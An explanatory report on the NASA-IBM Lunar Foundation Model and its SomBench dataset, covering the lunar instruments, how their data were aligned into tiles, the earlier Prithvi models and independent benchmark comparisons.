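# The NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model and its open dataset of the Moon

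## What NASA and IBM released in September 2026

The NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model (NASA-IBM LFM) is an open AI model of the Moon's surface. NASA and IBM released it on 10 September 2026, together with SomBench, the dataset they trained it on. The model takes in photographs, elevations and other measurements made by spacecraft in lunar orbit, and researchers can adapt it to map particular features. IBM (2026) named three initial uses in its announcement: detecting craters, outlining volcanic features called irregular mare patches, and predicting where ice may lie near the poles.

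The release consists of the trained model, the code for adapting it, the training data and a set of test tasks. The trained model is a file of weights, the many millions of numbers set during training that determine the model's output for a given input. The training data comprise nearly two million tiles, which are square patches of the Moon with all available measurements aligned to the same ground. Each test task pairs lunar data with known answers and a fixed scoring method. Two of the four tasks concern craters, one at about 100 m per pixel and the other at about 1 m. The other two concern volcanic patches and polar ice. Engadget's *NASA and IBM made an AI model for exploring the Moon* pointed out that other groups can build their own models from the training data, which are also public.

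Two technical papers accompany the files. *Multimodal-Multiresolution Foundation Model for Lunar Remote Sensing* (Fraccaro, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, and *SomBench* (Patil, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset. Their authors, many of whom worked on both papers, come from IBM Research, several NASA centres, the University of Alabama in Huntsville and other American institutions. The model is distinct from LunarFM, a European-led project with a similar name and a rival claim to be first.

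Kevin Murphy, NASA's chief science data officer, said in IBM's announcement that the agency took on the project because "collecting data is only part of the job" and NASA also has to make the data easier to explore. Juan Bernabé-Moreno, who directs IBM Research in the UK and Ireland, talked about connecting observations across instruments and about an open platform for researchers elsewhere to build on. The announcement also links the model to plans for a lasting human presence on the Moon.

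### The Moon's surface and the return of crews

The bright areas of the Moon seen from Earth are highlands, old crust crowded with craters, and the dark areas are maria (Latin for "seas", singular mare), plains of lava that flooded the lowlands later and have had less time to collect craters. Craters can last for billions of years because the Moon has no wind or running water to wear them down, so scientists estimate the relative age of a surface by counting them. According to IBM Research's *A rough guide for going back to the Moon*, scientists have catalogued more than two million large craters, and NASA now wants to document the smaller ones, especially at the poles. Mission planners also need crater maps to choose landing sites and avoid steep slopes and boulders.

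Irregular mare patches (IMPs) are small, rough areas in the Moon's lava plains. Lunar volcanic activity is thought to have died down about a billion years ago, yet some of these patches may be much younger. Michael Barker, a NASA lunar topography specialist who co-led the project, calls their ages "a matter of great debate" and expects that knowing more about where they are and what they are like would help resolve it.

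At the Moon's poles, the Sun stays close to the horizon because the Moon's axis has only a slight tilt relative to its path around the Sun. The terrain casts long shadows, which can hide rocks and craters from a camera. Some crater floors never receive direct sunlight. The temperature in these permanently shadowed regions (PSRs) can fall to about −246 °C, compared with as much as 121 °C in full sun elsewhere. Ground that cold may keep ice that would turn to vapour in warmer places. A crew could use the ice for drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel, which would otherwise have to come from Earth. Some high crater rims are in near-constant light and would suit solar panels.

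Artemis, NASA's programme for returning astronauts to the Moon, is heading for the same region. NASA (2026) describes its planned Moon Base as an outpost near the South Pole. In November, Dinner (2026) reported in *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* that the agency wants a base for astronauts by 2032 and had announced up to $10 billion in new contracts for launching and delivering cargo.

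As of early December 2026, no Artemis crew has landed on the Moon. According to NASA's overview of the programme, Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 on a flight of nearly ten days. Artemis III, planned for 2027, will stay in low Earth orbit, where its crew will practise docking with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing. NASA aims to make the programme's first crewed landing with Artemis IV in 2028. It will not choose between the landers until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

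Officials said in October that Artemis III was on track for the middle of 2027, with a fuelling test of the rocket due around the end of 2026, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). Hydrogen leaks delayed both earlier Artemis missions, and Aerospace America's *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks* (2026) described a new two-seal connection between the rocket and its fuel lines. On this schedule, no crew on the lunar surface could use a map of polar hazards or ice before 2028.

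### Why the existing data were hard to use

The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft that has circled the Moon since 2009, has produced nearly two petabytes of data, and its narrow-angle camera has taken almost three million images, according to Patil and colleagues. In an early abstract on the project, *Soma foundation model for multi modal lunar science using LRO datasets*, Zadrozny and Wittmann (2025) described much of the orbiter's data as still untapped and said the project aimed to cut the time researchers spend sorting data.

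The archives are public, but their data are hard to combine. Suppose a geologist wants to study one crater using a photograph, an elevation map, a temperature map and a gravity map. Each has its own projection, the method used to flatten a round surface into a map, and maps in different projections do not line up until someone converts them. The pixels also differ in size. They are about 1 m across in a sharp photograph and 20 km across in the gravity map, so one gravity value covers the area of about 400 million photograph pixels. Coverage varies too, with some maps limited to the poles and others leaving them out.

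A crater that stands out under a low Sun can almost vanish when the Sun is overhead. Patil and colleagues warn that viewing and lighting conditions can dominate the contrast in an image. Two photographs of the same unchanged ground may therefore look less alike than photographs of two different places.

Labels are scarce too. A label is the answer a person supplies for a piece of data, such as a circle around each crater in an image. Large craters are the exception. The Robbins catalogue, a hand-made global list, covers more than two million of them, but it was intended to be nearly complete only down to diameters of 1 or 2 km. Smaller features have far fewer labels. SomBench has 766 labelled image patches for its metre-scale crater task (though these contain 97,104 marked craters) and 130 for its task on irregular mare patches. Machine-learning models trained from scratch usually need far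 more.

These obstacles had also made it hard to tell which method worked best. Research groups tended to use data from a single instrument or a few hand-picked areas, so one group's scores were not very comparable with another's. SomBench is meant to help by giving everyone the same inputs, the same split between training and test data, and the same measures of success.

### How a foundation model learns to find craters

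Developers train a foundation model once on a large body of mostly unlabelled data, then adapt it to many tasks. One such task is crater detection, which means drawing a box around every crater in a photographic tile. A tile 512 pixels wide at 100 m per pixel covers a square of ground 51.2 km on a side.

The older way to detect craters is to train a neural network for that task alone. People draw boxes around the craters in many tiles, and a training program adjusts the network's weights until its proposed boxes fit the hand-drawn ones. Outlining volcanic patches would then require new labels and another round of training.

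A foundation model combines an encoder shared by all tasks with further layers specific to each task. The encoder cuts the tile into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each one, 768 of them in the NASA-IBM LFM, which describes the square in relation to its surroundings. A square on a crater rim should get a different list from a square on a smooth plain. The task-specific layers convert these lists into an output, such as boxes for craters, an outline for a volcanic patch, or a score at each pixel for ice.

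The encoder gets its weights in pretraining, which needs no human labels because the correct answers are already in the data. The training program hides parts of a tile and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the hidden parts better. A tile contains several modalities, meaning kinds of measurement or derived map, such as visible images, elevation and slope. The hidden part may belong to a different modality from the part the model is given. For example, the model may have to predict a photograph of a crater, including which wall lies in shadow, from the crater's elevations and the position of the Sun. To do this well, the weights have to capture something about how light falls on bowls and rims. The same information should help in finding craters, but that is a hypothesis that needs testing on labelled tiles.

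Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. For the coarser crater task, Fraccaro and colleagues attached a standard set of detection layers to the pretrained encoder and trained the combined model on up to 800 tiles with boxes marking the craters. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Freezing the encoder's weights and training only the output layers takes less computation. It also tests whether pretraining alone has captured the information needed to find craters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an intermediate option that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

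The main baselines for the NASA-IBM LFM's crater scores are general vision models pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned on the same crater tiles. Researchers could use these models instead, so the LFM has to beat them to justify its lunar pretraining. Fraccaro and colleagues used several, and IBM highlights one of them, SwinV2-B, in its published comparisons.

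The NASA-IBM LFM differs from SwinV2-B in both architecture and training data, so either could explain a better score. To help separate the two, the team also trained a random-initialization control, a copy of their model that starts from random weights and trains only on the labelled tiles. If the pretrained model finds craters better than this copy does, pretraining is the likely reason. If the copy itself beats the ImageNet models, the architecture accounts for some of the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the team chose different training settings for the two copies, including a lower learning rate on craters for the pretrained one.

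Chance also affects the scores. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the program presents the tiles, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. The same model trained on the same tiles with a different seed gets a slightly different score. Fraccaro and colleagues therefore repeated their main comparisons with five seeds and reported the average and the variation, or seed spread. If one model averaged 0.25 on craters and another 0.24, but each varied by 0.02 from run to run, the gap would be too small to rank them. Fraccaro and colleagues warn against ranking models on differences of this size.

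### The headline claims

In its announcement, IBM compares the model with SwinV2-B on three uses. For polar ice, IBM says the model makes up to 22% less error in identifying areas with high potential for ice. For craters, it reports an advantage of nearly 19% at about 100 m per pixel, with half the training data, but only comparable accuracy at metre scale, with fewer resources for fine-tuning. For irregular mare patches, it says the model captures the extent of the features 3% better. The three percentages are based on different measures, so they cannot be compared with one another. At the top of the announcement, IBM also gives an overall advantage of "up to 23%", which is not among the figures for the three uses.

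## The NASA-IBM partnership from Earth observation to the Moon

NASA and IBM had been building foundation models together for about three years when they released their lunar model. The first models learned from satellite images of the Earth's land, and later ones covered the weather and the Sun. Other researchers have tested the land models against ordinary neural networks, with mixed results.

### Models of the Earth and the Sun

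According to NASA, work on the first model began in January 2023, and the partners released it that July. They named it Prithvi, the Sanskrit word for Earth. Clark University, the European Space Agency (ESA), the US Geological Survey and Oak Ridge National Laboratory also took part, and IBM trained the model on its Vela supercomputer. The training images came from Harmonized Landsat and Sentinel-2 (HLS), a NASA collection that adjusts pictures from American and European satellites so researchers can treat them as one series. Its pixels are 30 m across, and it has a new picture of most land every two or three days.

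Prithvi had 100 million weights and learned from more than a terabyte of HLS images of the contiguous United States. In *Foundation Models for Generalist Geospatial Artificial Intelligence*, Jakubik, Roy and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it for four tasks: filling in ground hidden by clouds, mapping floods, outlining wildfire scars and telling crops apart. On the cloud task, it beat an earlier type of network by up to 5 percentage points on a measure of image similarity. The team also trained a copy without the pretrained weights, a kind of control the lunar team later used too. The pretrained version learned faster, and the team could remove many of the labelled examples without losing accuracy.

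Prithvi-EO-2.0 followed in December 2024, trained on images from around the world. Each of its 4.2 million training samples contained four pictures of the same square of land, with one to six months between successive pictures, so the model could learn both seasonal patterns and slower change. *Prithvi-EO-2.0* (Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues, 2024) described two sizes of the model, with 300 million and 600 million weights. Training the larger one took about 58,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. The team reported that the new model did 8% better than the old one on GEO-Bench, a standard set of Earth-observation tests, and beat six other geospatial models.

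The partners then applied the approach to other kinds of data. Prithvi WxC (2024), a weather and climate model with 2.3 billion weights, was trained on MERRA-2, NASA's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1980. Its developers adapted it to tasks such as adding detail to coarse weather maps. Surya (2025), named after the Sanskrit word for the Sun, has 366 million weights and was trained on images taken by NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory. Its uses include forecasting solar flares. IBM Research presents Surya and the Prithvi land models as forerunners of the lunar model.

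These projects are part of a plan by NASA's Office of the Chief Science Data Officer to have a foundation model for each division of the Science Mission Directorate. The divisions cover Earth science, the Sun and its surroundings, the planets, astrophysics, and biological and physical sciences. The lunar model is for the planetary division. The Moon was a natural choice because many instruments had already mapped it, and the team hoped the work would guide later models of other planets and moons.

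### From Soma to the released model

Early accounts of the lunar project described a broad range of uses, including geological mapping, the search for water, and checking landing sites for hazards. One of them called the model LunarFM, which is now the name of a separate European-led model. By the American Geophysical Union's 2025 meeting, the NASA-IBM project was called Soma, after a Sanskrit name for the Moon. The released model no longer has that name, but part of it remains in the dataset's name, SomBench.

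Much of the plan for Soma survived, including the encoder and decoder, the training method of predicting hidden data across modalities, and the three intended uses.

The data changed more. Soma's plan relied on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, mainly its camera images and the elevation models made from them, together with some static maps. SomBench draws on ten instruments from four missions, according to Patil and colleagues. It adds mineral maps from Japan's Kaguya spacecraft, gravity measurements from NASA's GRAIL mission and hydrogen measurements from Lunar Prospector. The Soma team used the angles of the Sun and the camera to make sure it covered varied lighting conditions, whereas the released model receives those angles as part of its input.

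The release also used a new design for combining the data. Soma was to merge its inputs into a single grid using layers that accounted for each image's resolution. The team instead adopted the design of TerraMind, an Earth-observation model that IBM developed with ESA. TerraMind learned from several kinds of data at once: radar and optical images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, elevations, land-cover maps and a vegetation index.

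The team chose TerraMind's design over Prithvi's for two reasons. Prithvi takes in one kind of image, repeated over time, while a lunar model has to combine photographs with elevations, temperatures and other measurements. Prithvi is also good at tracking seasonal changes, but this would have been of little use on the Moon.

The second concerns what the model predicts in pretraining. Prithvi fills in missing pixels, and its training penalises every difference in brightness from the original. Fraccaro and colleagues argue that this wastes effort on lunar photographs, where much of the fine detail is noise or an effect of the lighting. TerraMind predicts codes that each summarise a small patch of the image, which should leave out some of that detail.

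The argument is reasonable, but the team has not tested it directly, which would require training a Prithvi-style model on the same lunar data and comparing the two. Fraccaro and colleagues also say they have not yet run the experiments that would separate the benefit of their additions, such as the lighting angles, from that of lunar training as a whole. They kept only TerraMind's design and trained the weights from scratch, so nothing TerraMind had learned about the Earth carried over.

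### Who did the work and who paid

The same 22 people wrote both lunar papers. Seven were at IBM Research and six at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, which is near NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and had worked with it on the Prithvi models. The others came from NASA and two non-profit research organisations, the SETI Institute and the Universities Space Research Association (USRA). Some of them also held a second post at a university or NASA centre.

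Patil and colleagues list what each person did for the dataset:

| Institution | Main contributions to SomBench |
|---|---|
| University of Alabama in Huntsville | Methods, software, data preparation and baseline tests; Sujit Roy managed the foundation-model side |
| IBM Research | Methods, data preparation, figures and baseline tests |
| NASA Goddard Space Flight Center | Methods and checking of the data; Michael Barker managed the science side |
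| SETI Institute | Methods, software and checking of the data |
| USRA | The crater dataset |
| NASA Marshall and NASA Headquarters | Project administration; Marshall also helped with the baseline tests |

Four other people helped circle craters by hand. The model paper has no such list, but it names eleven authors as equal contributors, five of them from IBM. Three of the twelve on the dataset paper are from IBM. This suggests that IBM had a larger part in building the model than in assembling the data.

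Roy and IBM's Paolo Fraccaro were leading authors of both Prithvi papers and are the contacts for the lunar model. Rahul Ramachandran, who managed the NASA team behind the first Prithvi, is also an author of both lunar papers.

NASA paid for much of the work. According to the papers' acknowledgements, one NASA award supported both the model and the dataset, and the dataset work also had a second NASA grant and a cooperative agreement that supported two of the Goddard scientists. Through NVIDIA and the cloud company Voltage Park, the dataset team also had support from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing. Neither paper lists a grant from IBM, whose visible contribution was its staff.

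### How the earlier models did in comparative tests

The most independent evidence concerns the first Prithvi. *PANGAEA* (Marsocci, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve pretrained geospatial models on eleven datasets, with subjects including floods, crops and building damage. None of its authors worked for NASA or IBM, although the lead author was at ESA, a partner in the 2023 release, and later helped develop TerraMind.

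Marsocci and colleagues kept each pretrained encoder frozen. For comparison, they trained two ordinary networks from scratch on each task. One was a U-Net, a 2015 design still commonly used to outline objects in images. It had about 15 million weights, versus 126 million for Prithvi with its output layers.

With all the labels available, the U-Net beat Prithvi on ten of the eleven datasets. The exception was a set of French crop images. The scores below are for mapping tasks. Each is the average overlap between the predicted and correct areas, as a percentage of the area that the two cover together.

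| Task | Prithvi, all labels | U-Net, all labels | Prithvi, 10% of labels | U-Net, 10% of labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wildfire scars | 83.6 | 84.5 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Floods | 90.4 | 91.4 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Crops in France | 33.9 | 31.6 | 33.6 | 29.5 |
| Crops in South Sudan | 43.1 | 47.6 | 27.7 | 13.9 |
| Field boundaries in South-East Asia | 26.9 | 46.3 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
| Urban land cover in China | 46.8 | 60.5 | 30.0 | 52.6 |

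When NASA released Prithvi, it highlighted floods and wildfire scars as two of the model's uses. Prithvi came close to the U-Net on both, and it was the best of the pretrained models on wildfire scars. The images for both tasks came from HLS, the collection Prithvi had trained on. Prithvi did much worse on sharper images from other satellites.

Even with a tenth of the labels, when pretraining should help most, Prithvi still beat the U-Net on only three of the eleven datasets, one of them by a negligible margin. Another pretrained model, CROMA, was among the top two on six datasets in the same test. Pretraining can therefore reduce the need for labels, but the benefit depends on the model and the task.

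The test may have put Prithvi at a disadvantage because its encoder was frozen, while all of the U-Net's weights were trainable. Marsocci and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole model helped only in some cases. A later comparison found that it helped consistently.

That comparison comes from *GEO-Bench-2* (Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models on 19 datasets. The researchers fine-tuned every weight, allowed each model up to 16 trials per dataset to find good training settings, and then repeated the best run five times. They included people from IBM, NASA and ESA, and Fraccaro was one of the two corresponding authors, so this was not an independent test of the NASA-IBM models. Even so, the results were not especially favorable to their own models. The table shows each model's rank out of 14, with a large ConvNeXt network pretrained on everyday photographs for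 comparison.

| Model | Core set of tests | Needs bands beyond visible light | Images over time | Object detection | Pixels under 10 m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, 600 million | 5 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, 300 million | 9 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| TerraMind Large | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| TerraMind Base | 11 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| ConvNeXt-XLarge (ImageNet) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 |

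The larger Prithvi and TerraMind models did best on tasks that needed information ordinary photographs lack, such as infrared bands that help distinguish crops. On sharp colour images and on object detection, models trained on everyday photographs were usually as good or better. Simumba and colleagues suggest that the standard Faster R-CNN detection layers they used may favour convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt over transformers such as Prithvi and TerraMind. Fraccaro and colleagues used the same kind of layers to detect lunar craters.

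The NASA-IBM LFM's encoder is the same size as TerraMind Base, the weakest of the four NASA-IBM and ESA-IBM models in the core tests. The Earth results suggest that the lunar model should have its clearest advantage in mapping ice, where the input is a stack of temperature, shadow and terrain maps, and little or no advantage on metre-scale craters and volcanic patches, where the input is a black-and-white photograph. IBM's headline figures mostly fit this pattern.

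The large gain IBM reports at the coarser crater scale is more surprising, because that task is object detection in visible images. One possible explanation is that the test images come from the same camera, at the same scale, as many of the pretraining images. Prithvi also did relatively well on wildfire scars, where the test images matched its training data. If this is the reason, the advantage might shrink on images from a different lunar camera.

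The Earth tests also show how much a model's ranking depends on the choice of competitors. Fraccaro and colleagues chose stronger competitors than a U-Net trained from scratch, including two ConvNeXt networks. These were Base size, a fair match for the lunar encoder, but the ConvNeXt models that ranked so highly on Earth images were two to four times larger. The lunar team also trained its competitors with settings common for everyday photographs, and did not report giving every model the same number of trials to find better settings. Since the data and code are public, an independent group could repeat the lunar tests with larger networks and an equal search for settings.

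## The lunar measurements and how they were aligned into one dataset

SomBench combines measurements from ten instruments on four missions, the oldest of which flew in 1998. Some instruments recorded reflected sunlight, as a camera does, while others measured height, heat, radar echoes, neutrons or gravity. The NASA-IBM team had to fit all these measurements into the same tiles.

### What the instruments measure

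| Instrument | Mission | What it measures | Pixel size in SomBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow Angle Camera (NAC) | Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LRO), since 2009 | Reflected sunlight in black and white; height from pairs of images | About 1 m for images, 3 m for heights |
| Wide Angle Camera (WAC) | LRO | Reflected sunlight in five visible and two ultraviolet bands | 100 to 500 m |
| Lunar Orbiter Laser Altimeter (LOLA) | LRO | Height, by laser | 20 m to 1 km |
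| Diviner | LRO | Heat given off by the surface | 240 m to 15 km |
| Mini-RF | LRO | Radar echoes | 90 m |
| Terrain Camera | Kaguya, 2007–2009 | Height from pairs of images | 60 m |
| Multi-band Imager | Kaguya | Reflected sunlight in eight visible and near-infrared bands | 60 m to 1 km |
| Spectral Profiler | Kaguya | Detailed spectrum of reflected sunlight | 1 km |
| Neutron Spectrometer | Lunar Prospector, 1998–1999 | Neutrons escaping from the soil | 15 km |
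| Twin-spacecraft tracking | GRAIL, 2011–2012 | Gravity | 20 km |

The Next Web's *IBM and NASA release an open-source lunar foundation model* and CTV News reported nine instruments. They probably counted the NAC and WAC as one, because both belong to the same camera system. CTV News also described all four missions as NASA's, although Japan's space agency flew Kaguya.

The NAC's images are sharp enough to show boulders and craters a few metres across. The WAC's pixels are about a hundred times wider, but its colour bands give information about the ground's composition. For example, researchers estimate the titanium in lava plains from the ratio of ultraviolet brightness (at 321 nm) to violet brightness (at 415 nm). They calibrated this estimate against rock samples from the Moon, but Patil and colleagues caution that the estimate is less certain on freshly exposed ground.

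Kaguya's Multi-band Imager extends the wavelength range into the near infrared. Several common iron-bearing minerals absorb light at around 1,000 nm, so the instrument's images can be used to map olivine, pyroxene and other minerals. These maps stop at 55° north and south. SomBench's polar mineral maps, from the Spectral Profiler, begin at 80°, so the areas between 55° and 80° in each hemisphere have no mineral map from either instrument.

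SomBench includes two kinds of global WAC mosaic because the brightness of a photograph depends on both the ground and the lighting. One uses images taken with the Sun low, which brings out crater rims and ridges. For the other, the camera team adjusted every pixel to the brightness it would have under one standard arrangement of Sun and camera. This makes it better for comparing materials, because differences in brightness are more likely to come from the ground.

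The height data come from two methods. LOLA times the return of laser pulses. Stereo cameras photograph the same ground from two angles, and software calculates height from the apparent shift between the images. SomBench's main elevation map combines 4.5 billion LOLA heights with 43,200 terrain models from Kaguya. This combined map covers latitudes up to 60° and has a typical vertical accuracy of 3 to 4 m. Nearer the poles, the heights come from LOLA alone. SomBench also includes 585 much sharper local maps, called digital terrain models (DTMs), which the NAC team made with the stereo method.

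Many other layers are calculated from these heights, including slope and aspect (the compass direction a slope faces). To map permanently shadowed regions, researchers simulated sunlight over the polar terrain for a cycle of about 18.6 years and marked the ground that never received any. An error in the heights can therefore affect the slope, aspect and shadow layers. LOLA also measures the roughness and brightness of the ground without using the elevation map. Roughness comes from the scatter of heights within a single laser pulse, and brightness comes from the energy that returns, even in permanent shadow.

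Diviner measures surface temperature, and each of its 24 global maps shows the Moon at a different stage of the lunar day. At night, rocks stay warm longer than the surrounding dust, so researchers can estimate how much of an area is covered by rocks about a metre or more across. Another Diviner layer gives the depth at which ice could survive near the poles. This depth is calculated from measured temperatures and a heat model, and ice may not be present even where it would be stable.

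Mini-RF sends out radio waves with a wavelength of 12.6 cm and records the echo, so it works in the dark. The echo is sensitive to roughness at about that scale, including rocks just below the surface. Blocky ground and ice can give similar echoes, and Patil and colleagues advise against using this layer alone to find ice.

Lunar Prospector's instrument counted neutrons that cosmic rays knock out of the soil. Hydrogen slows neutrons down, so a shortage of faster ones suggests hydrogen in the top few tens of centimetres. GRAIL's two spacecraft tracked the distance between them, which changed with the gravity of the ground below. The resulting gravity map shows dense material beneath large impact basins.

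One layer, a geological map of the whole Moon, is a human interpretation of other data. The US Geological Survey (USGS) published the map in 2020, and it divides the surface into 43 types of unit by texture, composition and age. SomBench stores it in 60 m pixels, but its boundaries are much less exact than the pixel size suggests, because at the map's scale of 1:5,000,000 a millimetre on paper represents 5 km on the ground.

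### From raw images to aligned tiles

The team took most of the maps described above ready-made from the archives and only moved them to common grids, but it processed the individual camera images itself.

The team had millions of images to choose from, including more than 1.2 million from the WAC. It discarded night-time images and those with suspect data, then grouped the rest by location, the height of the Sun and the direction of the sunlight. It drew a balanced sample of 4,000 images per camera from these groups, then added many more images of features that interest scientists, such as volcanic deposits and solidified impact melt. The final selection had 63,468 WAC images and 11,302 NAC images, although not all of them were used in the training tiles.

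The team next calibrated each raw image with a standard software package for planetary images. This step attached the camera's position and viewing direction to the image, corrected for the sensor's uneven response, and reduced an echo that repeats signals between columns of the detector. A second program then laid the image over the combined elevation map and corrected the distortions caused by hills and the camera's viewing angle.

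The image also needed a map projection. A single flat map of the whole Moon would badly stretch some areas, so the team used a system of 92 smaller maps. According to USGS's *Lunar Grid Reference System Rasters and Shapefiles*, the system divides the Moon into 45 north–south strips, each 8° of longitude wide. The equator splits these into 90 zones, and two circular maps cover the poles. *Lunar Grid Systems, Coordinate Systems, and Map Projections for the Artemis Missions* (McClernan, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the system as a standard for astronauts, who will need to report their positions quickly and clearly.

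The strips use a transverse Mercator projection, which preserves local shapes, not areas, although Fraccaro and colleagues call these projections equal-area. A round crater stays round on the map, but the stretching of distances increases slightly away from the centre of the strip.

A program cuts the tiles from the projected camera images. For a WAC image, it moves a square window the size of one tile, 512 pixels or 51.2 km wide, across the image. It accepts a square if the visible image, the ultraviolet image and the elevation map have no missing pixels there, and if the square lies within a single map zone. After accepting a square, it moves the window by its full width so that the next tile does not overlap the last. After rejecting one, it moves the window only 120 pixels, or 12 km, to avoid skipping usable ground.

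A NAC tile of the same plain is also 512 pixels wide, but each pixel covers only about 1 m. The tile is therefore 512 m on a side, and 10,000 of them would fit inside the WAC tile. For NAC tiles, only the NAC image has to be complete.

In a second pass, the program attaches the other layers. It cuts each one to the exact edges of the tile, which raises a small problem: the pixels rarely fit a whole number of times. Across the WAC tile, the 60 m elevation map would need 853⅓ pixels. The program rounds to the nearest whole number and adjusts the pixel size to match:

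number of pixels = round(tile width ÷ original pixel size)

new pixel size = tile width ÷ number of pixels

The elevation map therefore gets 853 pixels of 60.02 m in each direction. The same map would need about 8.5 pixels to span the NAC tile, so it gets 9 pixels of 56.89 m there. When a layer's original pixels are much wider than the whole tile, the program stores a single value. The table compares the two tiles.

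| Layer | WAC tile, 51.2 km wide | NAC tile, 512 m wide |
|---|---:|---:|
| Camera image | 512 × 512 pixels | 512 × 512 pixels |
| NAC elevation, 3 m | Not attached | 171 × 171 |
| Global elevation, 60 m | 853 × 853 | 9 × 9 |
| Radar, 90 m | 569 × 569 | 6 × 6 |
| Night-time temperature anomaly, 240 m | 213 × 213 | 2 × 2 |
| Surface temperature, 15 km | 3 × 3 | 1 value |
| Gravity, 20 km | 3 × 3 | 1 value |

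A coarse map remains coarse after alignment, so thousands of neighbouring NAC tiles could share almost the same gravity value. Only the NAC image and the 3 m terrain layers show the shape of small features. The other layers give context, such as whether the tile lies in an area of unusually strong gravity or high titanium.

For most layers, the program blends neighbouring values when it moves them to the new grid. For the geological map, it copies the nearest pixel instead, because the map's numbers are codes for types of ground, and averaging two codes could produce the code for an unrelated third type.

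Ground temperature changes over the lunar day, so the temperature data has to match each image in time as well as place. The program attaches all 24 Diviner temperature maps to the WAC tile, then adds a copy of the map that most closely matches the Sun's position when the camera took the image. A user can then compare the photograph with an estimate of the ground's usual temperature at that time of the lunar day.

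The program marks missing pixels as missing rather than filling them with estimates. If more than 90% of a layer's pixels are missing, it leaves that layer out of the tile and records its absence in a catalogue. It also leaves out a layer with several bands, such as the mineral maps, if any one band is missing. Marking the gaps lets users decide how to handle them and avoids storing estimates that would be hard to tell from measurements.

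The rules are looser at the poles, where complete images are hard to find. Polar tiles need only some valid pixels in the camera image. The dataset can therefore include more polar ground, but the image may cover much less of a polar tile than of a tile from elsewhere.

### The size of the dataset

The process produced 963,609 WAC tiles and 1,000,113 NAC tiles. With every layer saved separately, they make up about 43 million files.

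The WAC and NAC sets have similar numbers of tiles, but the WAC set takes up 51.4 of the roughly 53 terabytes that Fraccaro and colleagues report. Each WAC tile needs more storage because a 60 m map contributes more than 700,000 pixels to it, compared with only 81 to a NAC tile, and because the mineral and colour maps have several bands each (see the table of layers).

Patil and colleagues give a smaller total, 42.48 terabytes. Both papers report the same number of tiles, but the dataset paper refers to files in netCDF, a common scientific format, while the model paper describes numerical arrays bundled for faster training. Different formats and compression are the most likely explanation for the gap of about 10 terabytes.

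Patil and colleagues also count slightly more source NAC images than Fraccaro and colleagues, 1,107 compared with 1,095. The higher count is the sum of 675 images from repeatedly photographed sites and 432 image mosaics that match the 3 m terrain models. Both papers report the same number of NAC tiles, so the other 12 images may have produced none, perhaps because they were smaller than the window. Neither paper explains the difference, which is too small to matter for most uses.

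### Why whole map zones are kept apart

A model needs to be tested on areas that were not in its training data. Otherwise it could score well by memorizing a particular crater, without learning what craters look like in general.

Assigning tiles at random would not prevent this, because the same ground appears in many of them. Live Science's *Powerful new AI model will map the moon's surface in more detail* described the tiles as overlapping. Each WAC image that covers a crater can produce another tile containing it, with the same elevations and minerals and only the lighting changed. If one of these tiles went into training and another into the test, the test would partly measure what the model had memorized.

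The team therefore assigned each of the 90 zones entirely to training, validation or test. Validation data are for checking a model's progress during development, and test data stay out of pretraining. Each polar cap is too important to assign to a single group, so the team divided both caps into separate areas. WAC and NAC tiles follow the same assignment, so a model isn't tested at 1 m per pixel on a place it was trained on at 100 m.

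The team aimed to split the data into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test. Because zones contain different numbers of tiles, the actual split was 78.3%, 12.0% and 9.7% for the WAC, and 75.1%, 15.7% and 9.2% for the NAC.

Holding out these areas is a strong safeguard against testing a model on ground it saw in training, provided that the test tiles come from them, as they do for the coarser crater task. It is a weaker test of whether a model can handle unfamiliar conditions. The held-out zones are scattered around the Moon and were photographed by the same cameras as the training zones, and a lava plain in one zone may look much like a lava plain in the next. A good score on them would not show that a model works on images from another spacecraft.

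### How much of the Moon the tiles cover

Each WAC tile covers about 2,600 square kilometres, and the tiles' combined area is roughly 67 times that of the lunar surface, so an average location should appear in dozens of tiles. This repetition is useful for learning how the same ground looks under different light, but it makes the number of tiles a poor guide to the variety of terrain. Patil and colleagues advise users to count distinct areas of ground, not tiles, when calculating statistics.

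The repetition is also uneven. Only 4,000 of the selected WAC images came from the balanced sample, while 52,110 were chosen for particular features and about 7,300 show the ten sites that the NAC has imaged repeatedly. The width of the images reduces this unevenness. An average pair of visible and ultraviolet images produced about 18 tiles, so even a pair chosen for a volcanic deposit includes a lot of ordinary ground.

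The dataset may also have a gap near the poles. A zone 8° wide spans about 243 km at the equator but only about 50 km at 78° latitude. A WAC tile is slightly wider than that, so it would cross into the next zone, and the program discards tiles that do. If the team applied this rule as written, the dataset has few or no WAC tiles between about 78° and 82°, where the polar maps begin. NAC tiles are small enough to fit within a zone.

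The metre-scale data cover a much smaller area. Even if no two NAC tiles overlapped, a million of them would cover about 262,000 square kilometres, or 0.7% of the Moon. The true figure must be lower, because 675 of the 1,107 images show just ten sites, three of which are Apollo landing sites. The number of images per site ranges from 20 at Reiner Gamma, a bright swirl on a lava plain, to 100 at a highland site.

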